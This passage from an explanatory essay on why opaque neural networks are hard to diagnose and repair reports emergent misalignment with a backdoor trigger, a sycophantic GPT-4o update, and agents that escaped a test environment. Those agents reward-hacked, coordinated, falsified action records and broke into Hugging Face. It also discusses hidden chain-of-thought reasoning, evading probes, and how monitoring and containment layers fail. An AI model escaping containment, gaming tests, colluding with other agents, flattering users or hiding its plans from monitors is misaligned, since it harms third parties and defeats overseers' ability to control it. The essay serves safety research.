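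The earlier network with two weights can show how this happens. Its weights were 1.0 and 0.5, and it gave the right output, 3, when both inputs were 2. Suppose someone complains that the network gives 2 for inputs of 2 and 0, when it should give 1. One training step on that example, at a learning rate of 0.1, lowers the first weight to 0.6 and the output to 1.2. But it also lowers the output for two inputs of 2 from the correct value of 3 to 2.2.

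If the engineers train on both examples until the network gets both right, the weights end at 0.5 and 1.0. This also doubles the output for inputs of 0 and 2, from 1 to 2, although nobody had complained about that output and neither example used those inputs.

By contrast, the programmer could read the shop's written rules and tell which requests would be affected by a new exception to the 30-day rule.

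Correcting a mistake can make a learned system worse. Sculley and colleagues describe a model whose input has a systematic error, such as a weight from a scale that reads too high. Training adjusts the model to the error, so its outputs suddenly change when the scale is repaired. They also warn against leaving a faulty model alone and training a second one to correct its outputs. The second model learns to offset the first one's mistakes, so fixing those mistakes later may harm the whole system.

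Taken literally, the principle is too strong, since many changes have effects too small to notice. Edits to written software aren't always safe either. Sculley and colleagues mention the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. But a programmer can find and delete obsolete code, whereas the network with two weights has no faulty part to delete. Its engineers have to retest every output they care about after each repair.

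### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues showed how far the effects of a change can spread when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored.

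The researchers classed about 20% of the answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. Some recommended dangerous acts, and others argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on both the insecure code and the assistant giving it to someone who had not asked for it. In another version, the training data mixed insecure and harmless examples, and only the insecure ones contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and almost none otherwise.

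Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues soon reproduced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

In June 2025 OpenAI researchers investigated why GPT-4o gave misaligned answers after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and found a feature that was normally active on the words of morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned model made them rarer. Training the fine-tuned model further on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored good behaviour.

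This is one of the most complete diagnoses of a fault in a large language model, because it combines controlled training runs with interventions on the activations. It does not explain why training strengthened such a broad feature when a narrow habit of writing insecure code would have fitted the examples just as well. Perhaps the broad feature already existed after pretraining, so strengthening it took less change than learning the narrow habit.

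The diagnosis also began with a lucky choice of test. A company that fine-tuned a programming assistant on this data and tested only its programs would have found only security flaws. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* cites this research as evidence that developers cannot anticipate everything a model will learn from a dataset. The experiments support that conclusion, though Goodfire has an interest in it because it sells tools for looking inside models.

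### A flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including newer data, a different use of the model's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked like an improvement. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

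For example, suppose the main reward favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.2. A new signal that favours the flattering answer by 0.12 does no visible harm, because the honest answer still scores 0.08 higher. A second signal like it would also do no visible harm on its own. But with both signals, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher, and reinforcement learning makes such answers more common.

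OpenAI's standard tests before the launch looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for flattery. OpenAI relied on the test results and user feedback, and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

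Engineers can restore an old version of a network without diagnosing the fault, because the saved parameters still work as they did before. OpenAI's diagnosis stayed tentative. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, its longer account said that each of several changes "may have played a part". OpenAI could have tested this by training with different combinations of the changes, but the longer account reports no such training runs.

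OpenAI decided to add tests for flattery to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions. The new tests can catch flattery, but testers are more likely to notice an unfamiliar fault, though relying on their impressions will sometimes delay a good model because a tester disliked its tone.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

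An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit a given weakness in a program. Some agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had overlooked several earlier warning signs. On 27 June, for instance, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call responders advised that it did not need to be stopped.

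Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including their chains of thought.

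This was enough to establish much of what happened. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them shared an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the weakness they were supposed to use did not make an attack possible, and they looked for ways to cheat instead.

The reports differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's account fits the evidence better, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers within hours of setting up the board. Their messages and reasoning show that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer and to fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no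 such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and passed.

METR also found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group and because they tended to help other agents. At least one agent refused. According to a passage quoted in readers' comments on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the agent decided the activity was malicious and that it should stay away.

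Why the agents had such tendencies is a separate question, and one that METR had agreed to leave out. OpenAI's answer has several parts.

Most of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks were 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents also joined the board more often when OpenAI let them work for longer, and hard tasks take longer, so the figures do not separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of working time.

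Training had also rewarded similar behaviour, which researchers call reward hacking. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI searched the chains of thought from past training runs and found that cheating and tampering with the test environment had become more common as training went on. Agents had also learned to share information without permission, which OpenAI attributes to training that rewarded them for working together through an official tool.

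This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is a series of examples and a trend. A more direct test would be to repeat the training without rewarding cheating and see whether the agents still attacked anything, but OpenAI's report describes no such experiment.

METR also could not experiment on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated it and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and these agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing.

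Readers on LessWrong objected to these restrictions, and one argued that the investigation could not count as independent because OpenAI could remove passages from the report. METR had already addressed some of these objections in the report, stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has also called for companies to investigate serious incidents routinely, including which "motives" drove them and how training produced those motives.

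### The chain of thought as evidence

Almost everything known about the agents' motives comes from text they wrote while they worked. There are good reasons to take this text seriously in this case. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and what they wrote usually matched what they did next. They put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small tests of this. But METR found that they showed no interest in falsifying their chains of thought. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

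Even so, a model's chain of thought can leave out something that influenced its answer. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave a wrong account of how it added 36 and 59, though it gave that explanation after answering rather than in a chain of thought.

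Engineers can test whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, affects its answer. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, then let the model finish. The answer often changed on some tasks and hardly ever on others. So a chain of thought may be good evidence of how the model reached its answer on one kind of task and nearly worthless on another.

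Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing a programming test and loses 1 point if a monitor finds a plan to cheat in its reasoning. Cheating openly earns 0 and cheating without mentioning it earns 1, so training favours hiding the plan. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for stating such plans, and it kept cheating but stated its intentions less often. One LessWrong reader points out that the danger depends on the reward, because training that rewards only clear writing, and not completing the task, creates no incentive to hide cheating.

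In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor. This matters for repairs as well as for catching misbehaviour, because reading the reasoning is often the quickest way to form a hypothesis about what went wrong. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face incident depends heavily on monitoring that reasoning. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be right for the internal model, which wrote openly about what it was doing, but it is weaker evidence that the system would work on a model whose reasoning is harder to follow.

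### Repair without an explanation

Engineers can often repair a fault without knowing its mechanism. OpenAI restored old parameters to undo an update that had made its model flatter users. Training on a few hundred good examples would have reduced emergent misalignment even if nobody had found the feature behind it.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers, AI systems that carry out research themselves, mitigated ten target failures, meaning that they made them rarer or less harmful but did not necessarily eliminate them. This suggests that a fault can be reduced before anyone can explain it. Researchers can do this by trial and error, as engineers do when they choose network designs, but someone must first identify the failure, and there must be a reliable way to measure it.

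A month later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope it was authorised to work in. The tests revealed the fault before the public got the model, but OpenAI evidently had no repair it trusted in time for the planned release.

This does not prove that the fault was beyond repair, or that an explanation would have saved the release. The fault may be harder to measure than a typical target failure. What a model is allowed to do differs between tasks, so it can learn to respect the limits in a set of tests and still overstep others.

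### Removing a fault or suppressing its signs

After the shop's repair, the model refused the coffee machine refund 100 times out of 100. Training may have weakened the link between loyalty and approval, or it may have left that link intact and added a second mechanism that blocks approval when a request resembles the 500 new examples. Both changes would give the same results on requests similar to those examples, but the results could differ when a customer mentions her ten years of loyalty in Spanish or in a note in the photograph.

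Changing a system prompt suppresses a fault rather than repairing it, because the parameters stay the same. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software the company uses in its products. Even if participation in the July attack had fallen by a factor of 100, seven agents would still have taken part. The tendency would also return whenever somebody ran the model without those safeguards.

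Further training changes the parameters but can leave much of a fault in place. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and undid most of its safety training. Since so little training brought the harmful behaviour back, the safety training had probably left the underlying ability intact.

Engineers can test whether a repair removed a fault or only suppressed it by recreating the conditions that used to produce it. They can remove the system prompt, rephrase the requests, train the model slightly on unrelated data, and check whether the activations linked to the fault still appear. If these tests find nothing, the fault is more likely to be gone, but a trigger they have not tried may still produce it. Suppression may be good enough for the shop if the shop controls the prompt and sees only ordinary customers. It is much less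 adequate for a company that publishes its model's parameters, since anyone can then train the model further and could bring the fault back.

Engineers can train a probe to detect a fault in a network's activations, then train the network to lower the probe's reading. Goodfire acknowledges that in simple versions of this method, the network learns to lower the reading while the fault remains. It reports better results when the probe reads a frozen copy of the network, which training cannot change. In its experiments with a language model, this reduced false statements, and the probe could still detect the remaining ones in the trained network.

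## Whether safety requires understanding the mechanism

After the repair, the shop still has to decide whether its model is safe enough to handle refunds. Many researchers think nobody can answer such questions about a capable model with much confidence, because engineers know so little about how it works. Their argument has four premises.

1. What a network does in a new situation depends on its mechanism.
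2. Engineers do not know most of that mechanism.
3. Tests cannot cover all the situations that matter.
4. No other evidence makes up for what the tests leave out.

If all of these are true, confidence in the model's safety should be limited, but the model is not necessarily dangerous. It might always behave well, even if its developers lack good grounds for predicting this. Opacity also makes it harder to show that a model is dangerous. Amodei wrote in 2025 that it made solid evidence of deception or power-seeking hard to find, which left people arguing from theory. The attack on Hugging Face has since provided more solid evidence of unwanted behaviour, much of it in text that the agents wrote.

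Almost everyone agrees that a network's behaviour depends on its mechanism, and that most of the mechanism of a large language model is unknown. Tests can cover the situations that matter for some systems but not others. Testing on a few thousand old photographs is probably enough for a network that sorts holiday photographs. Tests are much weaker evidence when failures are rare but severe, when attackers look for failures, or when a model may recognise that it is being tested. Most of the disagreement is about whether other evidence can make up for the weakness of tests in these cases.

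### Capability and autonomy

Suppose the refund network wrongly approves 3 requests in 10,000, at an average cost of $300. Over 100,000 requests, the shop loses about $9,000. It can accept this as an ordinary business expense without understanding the mechanism, because it knows roughly the worst that can happen. If the shop instead gives an agent access to its customer database, email and bank account, a single mistake could ruin the business, even if the failure rate is the same.

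The danger also depends on whether a person checks the output before it is acted on. Wood and Rebera describe a security service that uses an opaque system to flag possible threats. When the system flags someone who is unarmed, a member of staff looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. In an autonomous weapon, the same mistake can kill someone. Users cannot easily limit the weapon to situations where it is accurate, because they do not know which mistakes it might make or why.

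Wood and Rebera argue that people with good practical judgment can still use opaque systems responsibly. An experienced officer may notice something about a situation that no rule covers and decide not to use the system there. This is a reasonable answer when the officer has time and information. But as they point out, nobody can intervene quickly enough in high-frequency trading, and people who supervise machines tend to trust them too much.

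Agents that work for a long time also get into more situations that nobody tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of such a model revealed new kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. The model's persistence helped it solve hard problems but gave it more opportunities to do things its users did not want. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. This episode supports the premise about tests, but it shows that a developer can learn from failures while the stakes are still fairly low.

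### Medicines and people

A common objection is that people rely on many things without knowing how they work. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not show how it relieves pain until 1971. Patients had good reason to take it in the meantime, because it had helped so many people before them.

Drug trials can provide this kind of evidence because the conditions in a trial resemble those of ordinary use. Every pill contains the same molecule, which has the same effect whether or not anyone is running a trial. Doctors also prescribe it for particular illnesses at a limited dose. Trials can fail badly when the conditions differ. From 1957, companies sold thalidomide as a safe sedative without adequately testing it in pregnancy, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

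Governments responded to thalidomide mainly by demanding better trials, and they did not ban medicines with unknown mechanisms. Researchers did not find the main protein that thalidomide acts on until 2010. The comparison with medicines is therefore a good argument for using an opaque network for one well-tested purpose, but a weaker one for trusting a general-purpose agent, because people will give the agent tasks that nobody has tried before.

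Employers trust people without understanding their brains, but they rely on a lifetime of experience with people, who share a biology and much of their upbringing. That experience often lets an employer predict from someone's conduct in one setting how they will behave in another. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, and each new generation may behave differently from the last.

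Copies of a model also tend to fail together. Suppose a fraudulent message has a 1% chance of fooling any particular clerk. If 1,000 clerks receive it, about 10 will usually fall for it, and almost never more than 25. Then suppose a company replaces the clerks with 1,000 copies of one model, and the message has a 1% chance of working on that model. Most likely none of the copies will fall for it. The average number of mistakes is about the same, but the company now has a 1% chance that nearly all the copies will fail at once.

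The comparison with people does support a different way of making systems safe. A bank limits how much each cashier can pay out, requires a second signature for large sums and audits the accounts, so that even a dishonest cashier can do only limited damage. It does this without trying to find out what its cashiers are thinking.

### A record of reliability

The philosopher Juan Manuel Durán and his colleagues have developed a more general version of this objection, called computational reliabilism. In a 2021 paper that Doboszewski and Elder quote, Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that researchers who do not know how an AI system works may still believe its results if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results "most of the time". Scientists have long trusted microscopes and other instruments in this way.

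Doboszewski and Elder apply the idea to pictures of black holes. Astronomers combine signals from a few radio telescopes around the world, but the data have so many gaps that very different pictures could fit them. Astronomers use software to choose among these pictures, and the work is slow. The 2019 picture of the black hole M87* used data from 2017, and a picture published in 2025 used data from 2021. Neural networks could speed this up. Doboszewski and Elder would trust them only where other methods provide independent checks, but in those cases they see little need for the networks to be explainable.

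This is a convincing exception to the premise that no other evidence can substitute for understanding the mechanism, and it applies well beyond astronomy. If a network writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a simple program can check every line, regardless of how the network found the proof.

Astronomers can compare a network's picture with others before they publish it, but many uses of AI agents allow no such check. An agent that sends an email, for example, has acted before anyone can judge the result. Being right most of the time is also not enough when a single failure could be disastrous. And a system's past performance is evidence of its reliability only under the conditions in which it was observed.

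### Using readable models instead

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One of her examples was COMPAS, a program that uses a secret method to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. She and her colleagues had found three rules that were about as accurate as COMPAS. They predict another arrest within two years for a man aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. A judge can apply these rules without a computer, and a defendant can dispute them.

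Rudin's argument is strongest for data like this, where each input has a clear meaning. The readable model of pneumonia risk also closed most of the accuracy gap with the network. But nobody has written a short list of rules that can translate a novel or find a bug in a large program, so for these tasks researchers have to make the networks themselves easier to read.

In a recent attempt, OpenAI researchers trained models with mostly zero weights. They reported in 2025 that these models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of comparable ordinary models on simple tasks, but estimated that the models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At that rate, replacing a model that cost $1 million to train would cost $100 million to $1 billion. No developer could currently afford to replace its best model this way.

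Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"* suggests that making neural networks understandable may always limit their power. Its author, Dean Ball, compares the networks to markets and other systems that arise without a central designer. He cites the scientist Stephen Wolfram, who thinks that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no method of finding out what they will do is much shorter than running them. If training succeeds by using such processes, forcing a network to be understandable would make it less powerful. Ball concludes that laws should not demand perfect explanations, although he expects engineers to make networks fairly predictable.

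His distinction between explaining and predicting is useful, but irreducibility would not prevent people from proving limits on a system's behavior. Even for the erratic logistic map, people can prove that the values stay between 0 and 1. A proof of that kind would often be enough for safety, but nobody knows how to state or prove a similar limit for most of the harmful things a language model might do.

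### When explanations cause harm

Another objection is that a partial explanation may be worse than none, because it can make people too confident. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation and announces that it has found no circuit for deception. Suppose that before the search there was a 10% chance that such a circuit existed. Suppose also that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and that the team would certainly have recognised it in the part they examined. After the search, the chance is still about 7%. A manager who reads only that the team found no deception may think the chance is close to zero.

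Even careful explanations can turn out to be incomplete. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, such as carrying out one reordering of a list after another. A year later, Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed a different one. In 2025 Wilson Wu and colleagues found both incomplete and offered a broader account that included them. Each team had experiments to support its account, and these networks were tiny compared with a language model.

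Passing a test can also create false confidence, which is a reason to describe any evidence precisely. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state which parts of a model they examined and claim only that they found nothing in those parts. They also recommend combining such findings with tests of behaviour.

Research into mechanisms could also help developers build more powerful models before anyone can make them safe. This has already happened on a small scale. Interpretability researchers had studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. In 2022 Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used tasks based on this work to find weaknesses in a rival type of network, and then designed a better one. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to use interpretability for commercial advantage, and that he hopes this will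 push competitors to invest in it.

Attackers can also benefit. If researchers publish the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, someone with access to the model can search for requests that do not activate it. These risks are good reasons to be careful about what to publish, but weaker reasons to avoid the research. Developers have made models far more capable by trial and error, and attackers also bypass safeguards without knowing the mechanism.

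### Does understanding make models safer?

In a November 2026 survey on whether safety requires understanding the mechanism, Barez and colleagues find that many interpretability researchers assume it does, but that this assumption is "largely untested".

Some of the best evidence that understanding the mechanism helps with safety comes from studies of hidden behaviour. After standard safety training had failed to remove a planted behaviour from a model, probes on the model's activations could predict when the behaviour was about to appear. In a 2025 Anthropic test, one team gave a model a hidden flaw and four others tried to identify it. Three succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. However, those three could also search the training data, while the fourth could only send the model requests, so the result does not show how much the tools contributed.

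Knowing the mechanism can also make it easier to change a model without side effects. Barez and colleagues describe PISCES, a method for removing a model's knowledge of one subject. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find features related to the subject, then edits the weights that produce them. This lowered the model's accuracy on the subject almost to chance and damaged its other knowledge less than earlier methods did. According to the survey, some of the removed knowledge may still be accessible with the right prompt.

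*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* describes a smaller repair. When asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, the language model Llama 3.1 8B answered 9.11. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined the most active neurons and found some they had linked to the 9/11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a Bible, verse 9.11 comes after verse 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer. A tester could have discovered the mistake without looking inside the model, but would have had to guess at the cause.

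However, simpler methods often work as well as, or better than, those that examine or alter a model's internals. According to the survey, telling a model in its prompt how to behave often changes its behaviour more effectively than altering its activations. Barez and colleagues also cite research on AI agents that investigate other models. Agents with access to activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, had no clear advantage over agents that could only send the model prompts and read its answers.

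Kyle O'Brien and colleagues produced one of the strongest results for a simpler method. They removed texts related to biological threats from the data before training language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models remained resistant to learning the missing knowledge through 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of such text. The researchers did not need to know how a language model stores biology. But developers must know in advance which knowledge is dangerous, and a model with internet access may still be able to look it up.

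Finding a mechanism does not necessarily tell engineers how to change it. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues used a tracing method to find the layers where a model seemed to store particular facts. These locations were almost no help in predicting which layer to edit to change a fact.

Most of these comparisons involve behaviour that is already identified and measurable, which suits simple methods. Barez and colleagues think that understanding the mechanism matters most for finding intentions that do not appear in a model's outputs, showing that a model lacks an ability, and guaranteeing how it will behave on inputs unlike those in the tests. Fair comparisons are much harder for these tasks because nobody knows the right answer for a real model. The evidence therefore gives developers little reason to use interpretability for every safety problem, but it does not show whether they can do without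 it for the hardest ones.

The survey recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several. It opposes a general rule that developers must fully understand a model before releasing it, but allows for stricter requirements in high-stakes uses.

### Where researchers disagree

Amodei comes close to accepting the whole argument from opacity. He attributes many of the risks of AI, including misuse, to opacity. He writes that developers can only find out whether a trick gets past a model's safeguards by trying it, but that if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically. He calls it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how highly autonomous systems work.

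In his essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) it would become a dependable way to diagnose even very advanced models, much like an MRI scan. He worried that AI might become extremely powerful before then. The evidence published in 2026 is still far from the 2027 goal, since current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. Even if Anthropic reaches that goal, a model could still have problems that these methods miss.

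Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also want more interpretability research. They once told a large foundation to spend a billion dollars on the field if it could find a way. But they doubt that interpretability can catch up with AI at the current pace, and they think it would solve only part of the problem. People who could read an AI's plans would still need a way to change its goals. Hase's result about stored facts is a modest example of the gap between reading a network and controlling it. Yudkowsky and Soares also predict that very advanced AI would cause a catastrophe. That prediction goes well beyond the four premises, since it also depends on claims about what goals training produces, which would need their own support.

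Neel Nanda thinks interpretability is useful but expects less certainty from it. In a 2025 essay, he argued that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour would reliably detect a deceptive AI, and that developers should combine several imperfect methods. On this view, no other evidence fills the gap, but interpretability doesn't fill it either. That seems right for now, but it means he offers no route to high confidence.

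Yoshua Bengio, a senior adviser on the survey, would rather change what developers build than rely on interpreting large networks. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals. It could estimate how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm, and other software could block the action if the risk was too high. This would reduce the danger from autonomy even if no one understood how the agent worked. People would still need evidence that the estimates were accurate in new situations.

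### Safety cases

Developers have to decide whether to train and release models while these disagreements continue. They can set out the grounds for such a decision in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used such arguments for decades. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a safety case for every offshore installation.

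A safety case starts with one main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Suppose the shop claims that its refund model will never lose it more than $10,000 in a month. The payment program, which is ordinary written software, limits the model to $300 in refunds a day and sends everything else to staff. The model can therefore pay out at most 31 × $300 = $9,300 in a month, even if it approves every request, as long as it cannot change the payment program. A programmer can check the limit and whether the model can change it by reading code, without understanding the network.

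The limit doesn't protect honest customers, because the model could refuse all of them without exceeding it. To claim that the model treats them fairly, the shop needs evidence about how the model behaves.

In 2024 researchers began to work out what a safety case for an advanced language model might look like. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) considers the risk that a model might scheme, meaning secretly work against its developers. A developer could argue, mainly with evidence from tests, that the model is unable to scheme, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or that other safeguards would stop it. That year Anthropic also sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model whose developers could not rule out that it could cause a catastrophe or deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities. One sketch relied on interpretability,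 another on monitoring and restrictions, and a third on what the model's training had rewarded.

OpenAI published a proposal for reinforcement learning on 29 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the proposal has three parts.

- Alignment training means that developers check the training tasks, avoid rewarding models that cheat, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment.
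- Containment means that they isolate the model during training and use partly trained models to look for ways out.
- Monitoring means that a live system watches for harmful actions, alerts a person on call and can pause the run automatically.

OpenAI also recommends that automatic graders not see the model's chain of thought, so that training does not teach the model to hide its plans from the monitors. The company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The proposal covers training but not the use of finished models. None of the measures in The Indian Express' account requires understanding the model's mechanism.

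Some claims in a safety case can do without that knowledge more easily than others.

| Claim | Evidence from behaviour | Evidence from containment | Evidence from the mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model is unable to do a dangerous task | Experts try hard to make it do the task and fail; this is weak if the model may be underperforming on purpose | None | Could reveal an ability that the model is not using |
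| The model cannot reach the internet | Other models try to break out and fail | The main evidence, from the design of the isolated system | Not needed |
| Someone will stop a harmful action in time | Staged harmful actions show how many the monitors catch | Limited permissions and automatic pauses | Probes could provide an additional monitor |
| The model will not misuse the access it has | Tests and records of use, for situations similar to those already seen | None, though it can limit the damage | Potentially the most direct evidence, but no current method can supply enough of it |

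OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during training, so it depends heavily on containment and monitoring. It now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models only without live internet access, and it has its strongest models try to escape. OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack showed the danger of relying on isolation alone, and it uses several layers of protection in case one fails.

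How much these layers help depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model will try to do something harmful, a 5% chance that the monitors miss the attempt, and a 2% chance that the isolation fails. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 100,000. But a model that tries to cause harm may also be good at avoiding monitors and finding weaknesses in the isolation. If the monitors miss 50% of such a model's attempts and the isolation fails 20% of the time, the overall chance is 1 in 1,000. Developers can estimate these failure rates by testing the layers against models that are trying to defeat them, but a more capable model may find a method that the test models did not.

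Containment also becomes less useful once people start to use the model. A programming agent, for example, needs access to files, and often to the internet, to do its job. OpenAI therefore expects to rely more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system as it gives models broader access. The safety case then depends more on the claim that the model will not misuse its access. If engineers don't understand the mechanism, their main evidence for that claim is how the model has behaved so far.
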